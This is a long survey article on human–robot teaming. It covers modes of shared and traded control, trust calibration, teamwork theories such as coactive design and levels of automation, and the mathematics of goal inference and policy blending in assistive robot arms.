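# Humans and robots as teammates: shared control, mutual predictability and trust

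## What makes a robot a teammate, and what remains once the hardware works

Human–robot teaming is the study and design of work that people and robots do together, each depending on what the other does. The robots are physical machines, such as bench-mounted arms, wheeled carriers, vehicles and humanoids. A robot can be strong, precise and safe to touch but still be a poor teammate, and much of the subject is about why.

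*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) describes a laboratory study in which a two-armed robot and a person beside it fill tea orders at a table. Four cups of different colours are within the robot's reach, and the person has bins of ingredients in matching colours. For each order, the robot fetches a cup, the person collects the ingredients that belong with that cup, and both put what they have on a tray. The researchers designed the task so that the person has to work out which cup the robot is going for to pick the right ingredients.

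### Who is driving

The same table could run under several quite different arrangements of control.

In teleoperation, a person directly commands the arm's movements, from nearby or far away, usually through a joystick or a second arm that the robot copies. *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots* (Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova, 2013) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, "direct and continuous control". The practice is older than most robotics. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) recounts how Raymond Goertz built arms in the 1940s and 1950s that let people handle radioactive material from behind shielded walls. His first machines were controlled by a bank of on–off switches and gave the operator no sense of touch. They were slow and awkward, so he later linked pairs of arms with gears and cables that let the operator feel what the far arm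 was pressing on.

In supervisory control, the person sets a goal ("fill order three"), the robot works out the movements, and the person monitors and steps in if needed. William Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967 for remote robots. The Mars rovers work this way because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. An operator sets the destination, and the rover uses its own sensors to get there.

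A person and a robot can also take turns being in control, which engineers call traded control. In *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), a study of a simulated telepresence robot (a mobile robot through which someone is "present" in a distant room), the robot drives itself until the operator presses a button and takes over the steering. At the tea counter, the person would let the arm reach on its own and take the joystick only when it went for the wrong cup.

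In shared control, a person and a robot's software both contribute to the robot's commands at the same time. Sheridan and William Verplank contrasted shared control with traded control, in which "at one time the computer is active, at another the human is" (quoted in Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, 2018). In assisted feeding, for example, someone who cannot lift a fork pushes a joystick towards a bite of food while the robot turns the fork to the right angle and helps close the distance. The person and the software can also command different directions of motion, so their inputs need not be blended into one value. *Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control* describes this division for an arm with a camera at its tip, where either the person or the tracking software might steer sideways while the other keeps the distance.

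Abbink and colleagues define shared control more narrowly than most. They require a person and a robot to work together in one continuous loop of perception and action, on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes taking turns, as well as an alarm that only warns the driver, because the alarm does not act on the controls.

Finally, teaming means that a person and a robot, each with their own body, share one task. At the tea counter that Dragan and colleagues built, nobody steers the robot. There is no single command to divide, and the person can influence the robot, if at all, only through what it can observe or be told.

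The literature uses "shared control" and "shared autonomy" inconsistently. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace "shared control" to work for space operations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to robotics papers nearly twenty years later. They use the terms interchangeably because they find the usage now so mixed. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, extend "shared autonomy" to include teaming. The useful distinction is between a person and an autonomous system jointly controlling one robot, which is shared control whatever a paper calls it, and a person and a robot acting separately with related goals. Real systems often combine several arrangements, and a robot may switch between them within a single job.

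### What the hardware used to rule out

For decades nobody could have run the tea counter safely. Industrial arms were heavy and fast and could not detect people, so factories put them behind fences. Legs were a harder problem. In 2013, Goodrich and colleagues could cite Honda's Asimo climbing stairs, but many methods for planning such footsteps required the robot to stay balanced at every instant. People walk in something closer to a controlled fall and would topple if they froze in mid-stride.

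All of these barriers are lower now. In 1996 J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin invented the cobot, a collaborative robot meant to work near people without a fence. The first cobots were safe because they couldn't move by themselves. The worker pushed the load and the machine only steered it. Later cobots have motors, so makers keep them safe with light materials, rounded edges and limits on speed and force. The task matters as much as the arm, because even a robot with these protections is dangerous if it is holding a knife. Sensors have improved too, and McLeod (2026), in *Machine Guarding*, covers camera-based systems that monitor the space around an industrial robot in place of a fence.

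The International Federation of Robotics (2026) puts the world's working stock of industrial robots at 5 million, and most of these machines still stand apart from people. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that humanoid shipments have quadrupled this year, though most of the machines are in laboratories and showrooms. Falls and collisions remain active research problems. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most of them concern physical safety. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes one current answer, in which Agility Robotics' newest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. Kneeling gives the robot less far to fall, but also stops it from helping.

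### What goes wrong when every part works

Suppose the engineers have finished, and the counter has an arm that cannot hurt anyone and cameras that see the whole table.

Suppose the robot fetches tins of tea as well as cups. The person reaches for the mint tin, and the robot's arm, following a flawless path, arrives at the same tin. Javdani and colleagues describe this problem in a gift-wrapping task, where the robot has to know which box the person will wrap next, or it will get in the way and tie up things they both need.

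Three terms from their model recur throughout the field: goal, belief and policy. A goal is what someone is trying to bring about, here having the mint tin in their hand. The robot cannot see the person's goal, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each goal the person may have. With four tins and no other evidence, each starts at one quarter. As the hand drifts left, the tins on the left become more probable and the others less. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Javdani and colleagues model the person as following a policy aimed at one fixed goal. Their robot watches the person's actions, updates its belief, and chooses its own action based on that belief. A robot can have an excellent policy and still reach for the mint because its belief is wrong or because it keeps no belief about the person at all.

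Javdani and colleagues give two reasons not to make the person announce each goal aloud. Many goals lie on a continuum, such as where exactly to set an object down or how large to cut a bite, and nobody can name them precisely. Earlier work also suggests that collaboration suffers when people have to keep declaring what they want. Even a correct announcement may come too late. Once the arm is moving toward the wrong tin, the person needs a way to redirect it that is less drastic than the emergency stop.

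In the original task, only the robot fetches cups. Its arm twists as it moves, and the person leans back and waits. Dragan and colleagues call this motion functional, meaning that it reaches the goal and hits nothing. A common kind of planner finds such a path by sampling possible arm positions at random and linking them into a tree until a branch reaches the cup. The resulting motion can look bizarre. The arm may seem to be heading for the left-hand cup until the last moment, then end at the right-hand one. Here the person is the one inferring the goal, and the robot's movements are poor evidence of it. The robot still delivers the cup, but the person could have been collecting ingredients in the meantime.

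The remaining failure takes longer to appear. After the robot has brought fifty correct cups, the person stops checking, so when the fifty-first is wrong, the order goes out anyway. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the robot when its failure would have bad consequences. Reliance is whether the person then leaves the task to the robot, steps in, or switches it off. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that much of the later work builds on, use "misuse" for relying on a machine where its abilities don't justify it and "disuse" for rejecting abilities that it does have. They also note that reliance comes in degrees. The person at the counter might check every cup, every tenth cup, or none. They argue that trust guides reliance when the machine is too complicated, or events too unexpected, for anyone to understand it fully, as is true of nearly every robot for the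 person beside it.

People can rely on a robot they do not trust. Someone may distrust a robot arm but leave it running because they have even less confidence in their own control of the joystick. Musić and Hirche (2017), in *Control sharing in human-robot team interaction*, include this kind of self-confidence in their account of reliance. They also describe how the person in charge loses track of what the robots are doing as the robots take over more decisions. This is dangerous when the automation fails and the person does not react, reacts late, or no longer has the skill to respond. Aviation met this problem decades ago with autopilots, and Abbink and colleagues say that it persists.

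### Is the rest mostly a matter of minds?

Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) argue in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* that "teaming is mostly a cognitive rather than physical coordination activity". People expect many things of a teammate, some of them unconsciously, and each member of a human team has a model of what the others want, know and are about to do. A robot without such a model will fail to meet those expectations, however well it moves.

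Their best example is a search of a damaged building. A person finds a victim and needs a medical kit but does not know where to find one. The robot has a kit but is too busy elsewhere to deliver it, so it leaves the kit in a hallway that it expects the person to pass through and tells the person it is there. Putting down the kit is mechanically simple, and the hard part is working out what the person needs, what the person does not know and which way the person will walk.

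The example is persuasive, but it was made up to suit the argument, and the paper opens by setting aside the "technological hurdles" of hardware and control. Its claim therefore concerns the problems that remain once those hurdles are cleared, and nobody has measured how much of the total difficulty the hurdles account for.

There is good reason to think that hardware still matters. Delay alone can determine which arrangement of control is possible. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a robot that flew on the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1993 with a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds, which made it unfeasible to let the operator on the ground feel the forces on the arm. They also describe a later arm on the International Space Station, which had a direct link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds and let its operator feel the forces. Touch sensing is another limit. Goodrich and colleagues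 call some humanoids "under-sensed" because they cannot measure how hard each limb is pressing, so the operator cannot know either. Touch sensing over a humanoid's whole body is still under development, as Daniele Pucci, the head of one maker, discusses in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

The tea counter depends on the same things. To hand over a cup, the robot has to detect that the person is holding the cup, or it will let go too early or tug. If the arm takes longer to change course than the person takes to reach, it will be in the way even if it predicts the right tin. The speed limits that make a cobot safe also make the person wait longer for each movement.

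So hardware and coordination do not separate cleanly. One rough test is whether a quicker version of the same machine, with finer touch, would remove the fault. It would probably fix a fumbled handover, but the person still wouldn't know which cup the arm is heading for. It might also make a failure on the fifty-first cup worse, since people have less reason to watch a machine that seldom fails. By this test, Chakraborti and colleagues are right about a large class of failures, but their argument cannot support the word "mostly".

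Once the hardware works, three problems remain. The person and the robot have to share control so that the robot helps achieve the person's goal and the person can still redirect the robot. Each has to predict the other well enough to plan its own next move. The person's trust also has to match what the robot can do in the current situation. Psychologists and engineers who study joint activity, work in which what one party does depends on what the others do, derive similar requirements from human teams.

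### Kinds of evidence

Theory and formal models can show what follows from assumptions about how people and robots behave. Controlled experiments can show whether changing one thing about a robot changes how people work with it. Dragan and colleagues gave every participant the same cups in the same order and made every reach last equally long, so that only the path of the arm differed. But many experiments are small. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024 and found 41 with fewer than two participants; among studies with more than two, the median was ten. Abbink and colleagues concede that shared control researchers, themselves included, have often tested their designs in a "rather self-confirming" way.

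Observing robots at work can show which difficulties persist amid production schedules and untrained bystanders, but it seldom isolates a cause. Surveys can show what workers say they experience. Accident records can show that a kind of harm happens, but calculating an accident rate also requires knowing how many hours people spent near the robots.

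## Theories of teamwork: what a machine must be able to do

In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich, who studied how people work with complex machines, set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They built on Herbert Clark's research into how speakers and listeners make sure they have understood each other. They first asked what the members of a good team do for one another, and then which of those things a machine would also have to do.

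### What teammates owe one another

Klein and colleagues list four requirements for joint activity. One is an agreement to work together, which they call the Basic Compact. This agreement, usually unspoken, commits each party to put the team's goals ahead of its own short-term ones where necessary, and to give notice before dropping out. Their example is a driver rushing someone to hospital who turns on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to expect normal driving.

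Team members must also be predictable to one another, because nobody can plan their part of a closely linked job without a fair idea of what the others will do. They must be directable, so that each can redirect another as conditions change. They also need common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and know they share.

Teammates have to work to establish common ground, as Klein and colleagues saw at an army exercise. A critical event appeared on a large display that the whole staff could see. The brigade commander could not tell whether one officer had noticed it, and called the officer to make sure. Both may well have seen the event before the call, but neither knew that the other had until they spoke.

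### The ten challenges

The first challenge is to take on the duties of the compact. A machine has to work towards the joint goal, keep to its role and give notice when it cannot go on. If the arm at the tea counter jams without warning, the person goes on waiting for a cup. A warning light would let the person fetch the cup instead. Klein and colleagues doubted that any machine of their day, or any they could foresee, could enter into the compact as fully as people do.

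Four of the challenges concern what each party knows about the other. The machine needs an adequate model of what its teammates are trying to do, and has to read their signals. It also has to act predictably and make its own status and intentions obvious. Advanced flight computers had already left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing and what it would do next. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes one remedy for a humanoid's operator. Before the robot moves, a transparent copy of it on the screen goes through the planned motion, and an arm turns from blue to red if it cannot reach the pose. Reading people is harder, since a hand hovering over the ingredient bins may mean that the person is unsure, or only that the person is waiting for the robot.

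Another three concern changing course. People must be able to direct the machine, the machine must be able to negotiate over goals, and both must treat plans as provisional. Conventional planning software takes a goal and returns a complete plan, which leaves no place for a teammate to say that the goal has changed. A robot sent to clear a corridor may learn halfway through that someone needs a stretcher. It would have to tell its team about the conflict and be ready to abandon the job. A robot's design affects how easily people can redirect it. Calvert's operators can edit one step of a door-opening routine while the robot is running, whereas the systems that learn door opening by trial and error mostly need retraining.

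The last two challenges are managing attention and limiting the effort that coordination takes. Klein and colleagues describe an autopilot that compensates for ice on one wing without the crew noticing. When it nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew has to take over an aircraft that is already in trouble. A humanoid that shifts its balance without warning to make up for a slipping load could surprise a co-worker in the same way. An alarm at a fixed threshold tends to sound too early or too late, and a robot that announced every movement would be exhausting to work with. Calvert proposes showing the operator the most about the parts that fail most often. If a robot walks reliably but its object detector often misses things, the screen should always show the detector's output and can leave out the balance data.

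### Adaptable or predictable?

Klein and colleagues warned that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable. People readily hand a task to a simple mechanism whose workings they can see, but hesitate with a complex one. The more a machine adjusts to its operator's way of working, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust in return, because the machine's adjustments are confusing.

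Suppose the robot at the tea counter always fetches the nearest cup first. After a dozen orders, the person knows the rule and collects the matching ingredients without looking up. Meanwhile, the robot has been recording which ingredients the person finds fastest, and it starts fetching cups in that order instead. The person, still relying on the old rule and not looking up, picks up the wrong ingredients, even though the new order should suit them better. Once the person changes habits, the robot's records are out of date too, and the two can go on adjusting to each other without settling.

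Klein and colleagues suggested that adaptation might make a robot less predictable, but they reported no experiment on it. This cannot be true of every kind of adaptation, because predictability depends on what the person expects. A robot that changes its behaviour to match those expectations becomes easier to predict. The danger comes from changes that the person neither sees nor has reason to expect. A robot could reduce this danger by changing its behaviour only between orders and announcing the change first.

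Klein and colleagues' own remedy was "policies", explicit limits on a machine's behaviour that people can change while it is running. An example is "nearest cup first unless I say otherwise". Under this policy, the robot could still learn how fast to move or where to set the cup down, and the person could still work without looking up. However, the task would take longer whenever a different order would have been faster.

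### Coactive design: who depends on whom

A list of challenges gives an engineer little to build from. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) makes the same criticism of theories of teamwork in general, and offers a method for deriving specific features of the robot and its interface from the task. Bradshaw and Feltovich worked on both the list and the method.

The method starts with dependence. Someone depends on help when they lack something they need to do a job competently, such as a skill, knowledge, battery charge or time. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties manage these needs. Some relationships are hard, meaning that the job cannot be done without them. Others are soft, meaning that the job can be done alone but goes better with help, as when someone says "watch your step". Johnson and colleagues believe that the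 difference between a good team and a great one is often how it handles soft relationships, but they base this on their own observations and give no measurements.

Each relationship can create further needs. A guide dog helps a blind person find the way, but the person then needs a means of telling the dog where to go.

Johnson and colleagues argue that teammates require observability, predictability and directability of each other. Observability means that each can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge of the task. Predictability and directability come from Klein and colleagues' list, and directability includes suggestions and timely warnings as well as commands. All three apply in both directions. The designer should aim for only enough of each, since too much information can do as much harm as too little.

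The designer breaks the job into subtasks, lists what each one requires, and assigns each a performer and a supporter. Both get a colour rating. For the performer, green means able to do the subtask alone, yellow means able but not always reliable, orange means able to contribute but not to finish, and red means unable. For the supporter, green means that help would save time, yellow that it would improve reliability, orange that it is essential, and red that no help is possible. The designer then repeats the exercise with the roles swapped.

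Johnson and colleagues apply this to a robot that Terrence Fong built in 2001. The robot could steer around obstacles but, unlike a person, could not always tell which ones it could safely drive through. So it had to ask for help reliably before going on, the person had to be able to see the obstacle, and the person's answer had to change the robot's path. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided on its own.

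### Opening a door together

In *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles*, Calvert, Anderson and colleagues (2023) drew up a chart of this kind for a humanoid called Nadia and the operator teaching it to open a door with a lever handle. The chart showed that the operator could not judge the handle's position from the robot's camera and had to go and look at the door. The operator also could not know beforehand whether a grasp would release the latch. After a failed attempt, the operator sometimes walked up and pushed on the robot's hand to gauge the forces.

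The person in that chart is teaching the robot, but a co-worker has different needs. Suppose a humanoid and a person carrying a large box reach a door that opens towards them and is pulled shut by a spring. *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2024) explains that at such a door the robot has to stand clear of the panel as it swings, then keep an arm in the way so that the door cannot latch again. With made-up but plausible ratings, the analysis might look like this.

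| Subtask | Robot as performer | Person as supporter | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the handle | Yellow: sometimes misplaces it | Yellow: can see the mistake | The person can see where the robot is about to reach and can correct it by voice |
| Turn the handle and release the latch | Yellow: the grasp can slip | Yellow: can hear whether the latch has released | The robot pauses before pulling, and the person can ask for another try |
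| Pull the door open | Green: can do it alone | Green: can step back and save time | The person knows when the door will swing and how far, and the robot can see where the person is standing |
| Hold the door while the person goes through | Yellow: can misjudge when the person is clear | Yellow: can say "wait" or "I'm through" | The person can count on the robot not to let go early, and the robot responds to both phrases |

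When the roles are swapped, the person scores red for turning the handle because they have no free hand, so the robot's help becomes essential. This is the only hard relationship here. A designer who looked only for what one party cannot do would build a robot that opens doors but leave out the pause, the spoken corrections and the word "wait". That robot would get through most doors but would occasionally let one close on someone.

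The analysis has to be repeated whenever the design changes. Johnson and colleagues learned this while preparing a simulated humanoid to pick up a hose. They recorded one successful attempt as a script and had the robot replay it. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. After many failures, they let the operator step through the script and preview each action. A failure still meant starting again, so they also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the competition they built the system for, half of the fifty scripts they ran needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered each time.

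### Modelling the teammate's mind

Coactive design often lets the person supply what the robot lacks. Johnson and colleagues did not teach their robot to recognise the hose, because the operator could mark it on the screen. Chakraborti and colleagues would have the robot do more of this work itself, by estimating what the person wants and knows.

One classification divides robots into four types by how much each one models. A behaviour-based robot combines simple reactions and keeps no model of the world. At the tea counter, it might stop whenever a hand came close. A goal-based robot can predict the effects of its actions, so it can plan a path to a cup, but someone has to give it the goal. A proactive robot also models the people around it, inferring their goals, abilities, preferences and knowledge from what they do. It could work out which ingredient the person is reaching for and fetch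 the matching cup. A social robot adds a model of how people see the robot itself, including what they expect of it and how far they trust it. If it estimated that the person expects the nearest cup first, it could keep to that order or explain the change.

In the older design, a goal-based robot repeatedly senses the world, updates its model, plans and acts. Chakraborti and colleagues add the person to every step. Sensing now includes asking questions and looking for evidence of what the person intends or how busy they are. The model includes the person's beliefs, goals and workload as well as the positions of objects, with predictions of how the robot's actions will change them. When planning, the robot considers what an action will lead the person to think as well as how it will change the world. Acting includes speaking and leaving things where the person will notice them. Later formal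 work covers plans that match what the person expects and explanations that correct what the person believes about the robot.

Their search-and-rescue scenario has two teams, each with one person and one robot. The first robot finds a heavy object blocking an entrance, judges from its model of its partner's strength that the partner could not lift it, and moves it. The second robot infers that its partner is about to break down a door, which might make a board fall, and gets into position to catch the board. The teams then learn of a third area to search, and each person assumes that the other will take it. The first robot sees that both people are busy, so it takes the area itself and tells its partner. Later it borrows equipment from the second team with the agreement of that team's human member, but does not tell its own partner, who is already busy.

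That last choice shows that two of Klein and colleagues' demands can conflict. Keeping quiet spares the partner's attention but leaves the partner with an outdated idea of where the robots and the equipment are. Whether silence was right depends on how well the robot has estimated what its partner needs to know. Chakraborti and colleagues accept that any such estimate will be incomplete and uncertain, but their scenario works because they wrote it so that every inference is correct.

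The two approaches rest on different assumptions about whether reliable inference or human attention is scarcer. An operator at a screen can mark a hose in seconds, but a rescuer treating a casualty may have no attention to spare, so a robot that guesses well is much more useful there.

### Are levels of automation any use?

Many designers start by asking how much the machine should do. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation in a report on underwater robots. In the condensed version that most people cite, the human does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action. At level 10 the computer ignores the human. Later researchers proposed systems that would move between levels as they ran.

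Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that the scale is a poor basis for designing teams. They doubt that the levels are in order. A computer that offers options seems to have less autonomy than one that chooses, but if it filters the options and the person has no other source, it may hold most of the power. They also point out that autonomy depends on how the task is defined. Some cars in the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. If the task is defined as following an empty road, the same cars are fully autonomous. The scale also hides work done in parallel. In one of the original levels, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", so the human must be watching throughout, but the accompanying diagram has no stop function.

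Sheridan and Verplank drew up their table of levels for "a single elemental decisive step", and Johnson and colleagues blame later researchers for applying it to whole jobs. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels.

Defenders of levels can cite experiments. In *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload in a Dynamic Control Task*, Mica Endsley and David Kaber (1999) divided a job into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Each level split these functions differently between person and computer, and thirty people tried the levels in a simulation in which the automation sometimes failed. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had no part in carrying out the actions recovered less well. In a 2018 exchange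 about the scales, Endsley maintained that the level of automation is a key design decision. Kaber acknowledged that the existing schemes rest on untested assumptions, and wanted better models of how people behave under them.

A designer can use a result like that, and no comparable result supports interdependence tables. But Endsley and Kaber got it by separating the functions, and critics complain that a single number lumps functions together. The remaining dispute is whether deciding who does what is enough. In the door example, "the robot carries out the action" is a correct allocation but leaves out the word "wait". Levels seem good for the first rough division of work and for experiments that compare divisions, but they are much less useful for working out what the parties then need to tell each other.

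### Is "teammate" the right word?

In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass examined whether robots meet the requirements for team members identified in research on human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them. They recommended looking for other ways to organise groups of people and robots.

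In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate". He argues that it encourages designers to imitate people when a machine's strengths lie elsewhere, and that it obscures people's responsibility for the outcome. He prefers to talk of powerful tools and "tele-bots" that people operate. He also rejects a single scale from human control to automation, because he treats the two as separate quantities that can both be high at once.

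In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson (2023) add a political objection. They argue that collaboration suggests partners of similar standing who can both bear responsibility, whereas an artificial "co-worker" is a product that a third party owns and runs.

Klein and colleagues expected that machines might one day join teams as a small child or a novice does, taking instructions literally and anticipating badly. Coactive design requires even less. Under Johnson and colleagues' 2014 definition, the parties need complementary roles in one activity but don't need similar minds. A guide dog, one of their examples, meets this definition even though it doesn't understand why its owner is going to the bank.

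The dog is a good answer to Groom and Nass, since people do work well with partners that have no humanlike mind. It is a weaker answer to Shneiderman or Evans and colleagues, because people hold the dog's owner responsible, not the dog. The camps would agree on most engineering questions. For example, a robot at the spring-loaded door needs the same pause and the same response to "wait" whether it is a tool or a teammate. They disagree about how much initiative a robot should take. Chakraborti and colleagues' robot decides for itself to take on a third search area and then tells its partner, while Shneiderman would presumably want a person to assign it.

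The word "teammate" fairly describes how humans and robots work together, since each one's actions depend on the other's, but it misleadingly suggests that the robot is bound by commitments. Engineers can build a robot that gives notice before it stops, but the robot has no obligation to give that notice, and someone else is responsible if it doesn't.

### From requirements to results

Klein and colleagues drew their requirements from human teams and from experience with automation in fields such as aviation. Those sources make the requirements good hypotheses about robots, but do not show that a robot that meets them will do better work.

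Coactive design has the most impressive record. Johnson and colleagues used it in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition in which 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid over a delayed connection. Their team won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. But Johnson and colleagues had invented the method themselves, and they had also put great effort into the robot's walking. Nobody built a second version of their system by another method for comparison. They say that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without coactive design.

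Comparing many teams gives only limited evidence of how much the interface affects performance. In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) examined correlations between how teams worked with their robots and how well they performed. They found that teams tended to do better when they balanced the operator's capabilities with the robot's. But teams with better interfaces may also have had better robots or more practice. The same problem arises within one laboratory. By 2024, Calvert and colleagues had a humanoid going through doors in 20 to 30 seconds, many times faster than with their laboratory's earlier methods. They credit the coactive interface, but also faster joints, better arms, quicker perception and software that lets movements overlap.

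The theories are also vague about quantity and timing. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) criticises conceptual design frameworks as qualitative or static, with no account of how coordination unfolds over time. The door table calls for a pause before the robot pulls, but gives no way to work out whether half a second is long enough or three seconds is annoyingly long. "Sufficient" observability is similarly vague, because an analyst can blame any failure on too little of it after the fact. A real test would fix the requirement in advance and vary only whether the robot meets it. The robot, door and people would stay the same, and the robot would respond to "wait" in half the trials and ignore it in the rest.

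## Models of shared control: how human and robot commands are combined

A robot's motors need one definite command many times a second, so shared-control software needs a rule for how much of that command comes from the person, how much from the robot, and when the proportions change.

### From space robots to a standard design

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's first shared control systems monitored the operator's inputs, inferred the task and chose actions to suit it. Hagenow and colleagues also describe two techniques that became popular in later systems. Oussama Khatib's artificial potential fields steer a robot as if obstacles repelled it and the goal attracted it. Louis Rosenberg's virtual fixtures use software to keep a tool on a line or out of a region while the person moves it, much as a ruler guides a pencil. The robot in ROTEX, a German experiment flown on the Space Shuttle Columbia,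 was partly autonomous. It used its own sensors to make fine corrections, such as those needed to turn a shaft, because corrections from the ground would have arrived too late.

Hagenow and colleagues sort the 195 recent papers in their review by what the person gains. In 111, the main gain is better input, as when software steadies a shaky hand or fills in commands the person cannot give through a crude interface. In another 43, the person has to give less input, and in 31, the person is free to do something else for part of the task. In the remaining 10, one person gets more done by running several robots.

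Many of these systems work in three steps, which *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) lists as intent estimation, planning and policy blending. The robot infers what the person is trying to do, plans how it would do that itself, and combines its own command with the person's. Dragan and Srinivasa showed in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* that earlier assistance methods also fit this pattern, even where their designers had described them quite differently.

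### Inferring the goal

Suppose a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two tins on a shelf: mint on the left (goal A) or black tea on the right (goal B). To work out from the joystick which tin the person wants, the robot needs a model of how people with each goal would push it.

The usual model is a noisily rational user, someone who tends to choose commands that lead efficiently to the goal but makes mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In the version that Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, adopted, the probability of a sequence of commands ξ falls exponentially with its cost C for a person who has goal g:

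p(ξ | g) ∝ exp(−C_g(ξ))

The cost might be the distance travelled, or a function learned from demonstrations. The likelihood of a single push of the stick depends roughly on how much worse it is than the other pushes available, assuming the person carries on sensibly afterwards. If a push to the left wastes 0.7 more units of cost for someone who wants the black tea than for someone who wants the mint, it is about twice as likely to come from the person who wants the mint, since e^0.7 is about 2.

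Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the goal:

p(A | u) = p(u | A) p(A) / [p(u | A) p(A) + p(u | B) p(B)]

The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each tin. One command u that is twice as likely under A as under the other tin raises the robot's belief in A to (2 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or 0.67. A second such command raises it to (2 × 0.67) / (2 × 0.67 + 1 × 0.33), or 0.80, and a third to 0.89.

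Many systems infer the person's goal only from where the arm started and where it is now. Once the robot is helping, this creates a feedback loop. The robot moves the arm towards the mint because the mint seems likely, and the arm's new position then makes the mint seem even more likely. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the robot's belief from the person's commands alone.

The rule also treats every joystick reading as new evidence. Someone who holds the stick to the left for a second to get round a kettle produces many readings that all favour the mint. Unless the cost function includes the kettle, the robot can become nearly certain of the wrong tin.

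A more basic limit is that the robot considers only the goals on its list. The probabilities it assigns to them must add up to one, even when the person wants something else. *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming* (Matsumoto and Riek, 2022) gives the example of someone who wants to dust a shelf with a robot trained only to help pick things up. If that robot inferred goals in the way just described, each sweep of the duster would raise the probability that the person wanted whatever object lay in its path, and the robot would start trying to grasp that object.

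### Blending the two commands

Once the robot has a likely goal, it can plan its own command r for reaching it. Policy blending then takes a weighted average of this and the person's command u:

a = (1 − α)u + αr

Here a is the command that the arm carries out, and α is the arbitration weight. At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the robot does. The difficult part is choosing α. As an illustration, suppose that the robot does nothing until its belief b in the likelier goal passes 0.6, and then adds help in proportion:

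α = max(0, (b − 0.6) / 0.4)

After the first command to the left, b is 0.67 and α is 0.17, so five-sixths of the arm's movement still comes from the person. After the second, b is 0.80 and α is 0.5. If b reached 1, the joystick would have no effect, so a sensible designer would cap α below 1.

Designers have tried many rules for setting α. Some increase α as the arm approaches the inferred goal, and others use a different α for each direction of movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that no single rule works in every case, because good arbitration depends on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user.

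The best α also depends on where the obstacles are. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, simulated a robot replaying a path that someone had demonstrated around an obstacle. He then moved the obstacle into the path and added a simulated operator, who pushed away from the obstacle whenever the robot came close. The best α was the highest one that still let this operator prevent a collision. It was 0.1 with the obstacle in one new position and 0.6 in another, so a robot tuned for the second layout would have collided with the obstacle in the first.

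Maeda's alternative has no explicit α. The robot moves as if a damped spring attached it to the goal. The person can push the arm off its path, and the spring draws it back when the push ends. In the simulation, this method avoided the obstacle in both positions. Somebody still has to choose the spring's stiffness, and Maeda shows that near the goal it plays the same role as an arbitration weight. However, the choice of stiffness seems to matter less from one scene to the next than the choice of α.

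### Two safe commands, one collision

A badly chosen α can make the robot intervene too much or too little. Worse, as Pete Trautman pointed out, the average of two good commands can be a bad one.

Suppose the person and the robot agree on the goal, but a kettle stands between the arm and the goal. The person steers left of the kettle with the command (−1, 1), where the first number is sideways movement and the second is forward movement. The robot's planner steers right with (1, 1). Either route is safe, but with α = 0.5 the blend is (0, 1), which drives the arm straight into the kettle. If the kettle blocks every path with a sideways component smaller than 0.4 in either direction, then every α between 0.3 and 0.7 causes a collision.

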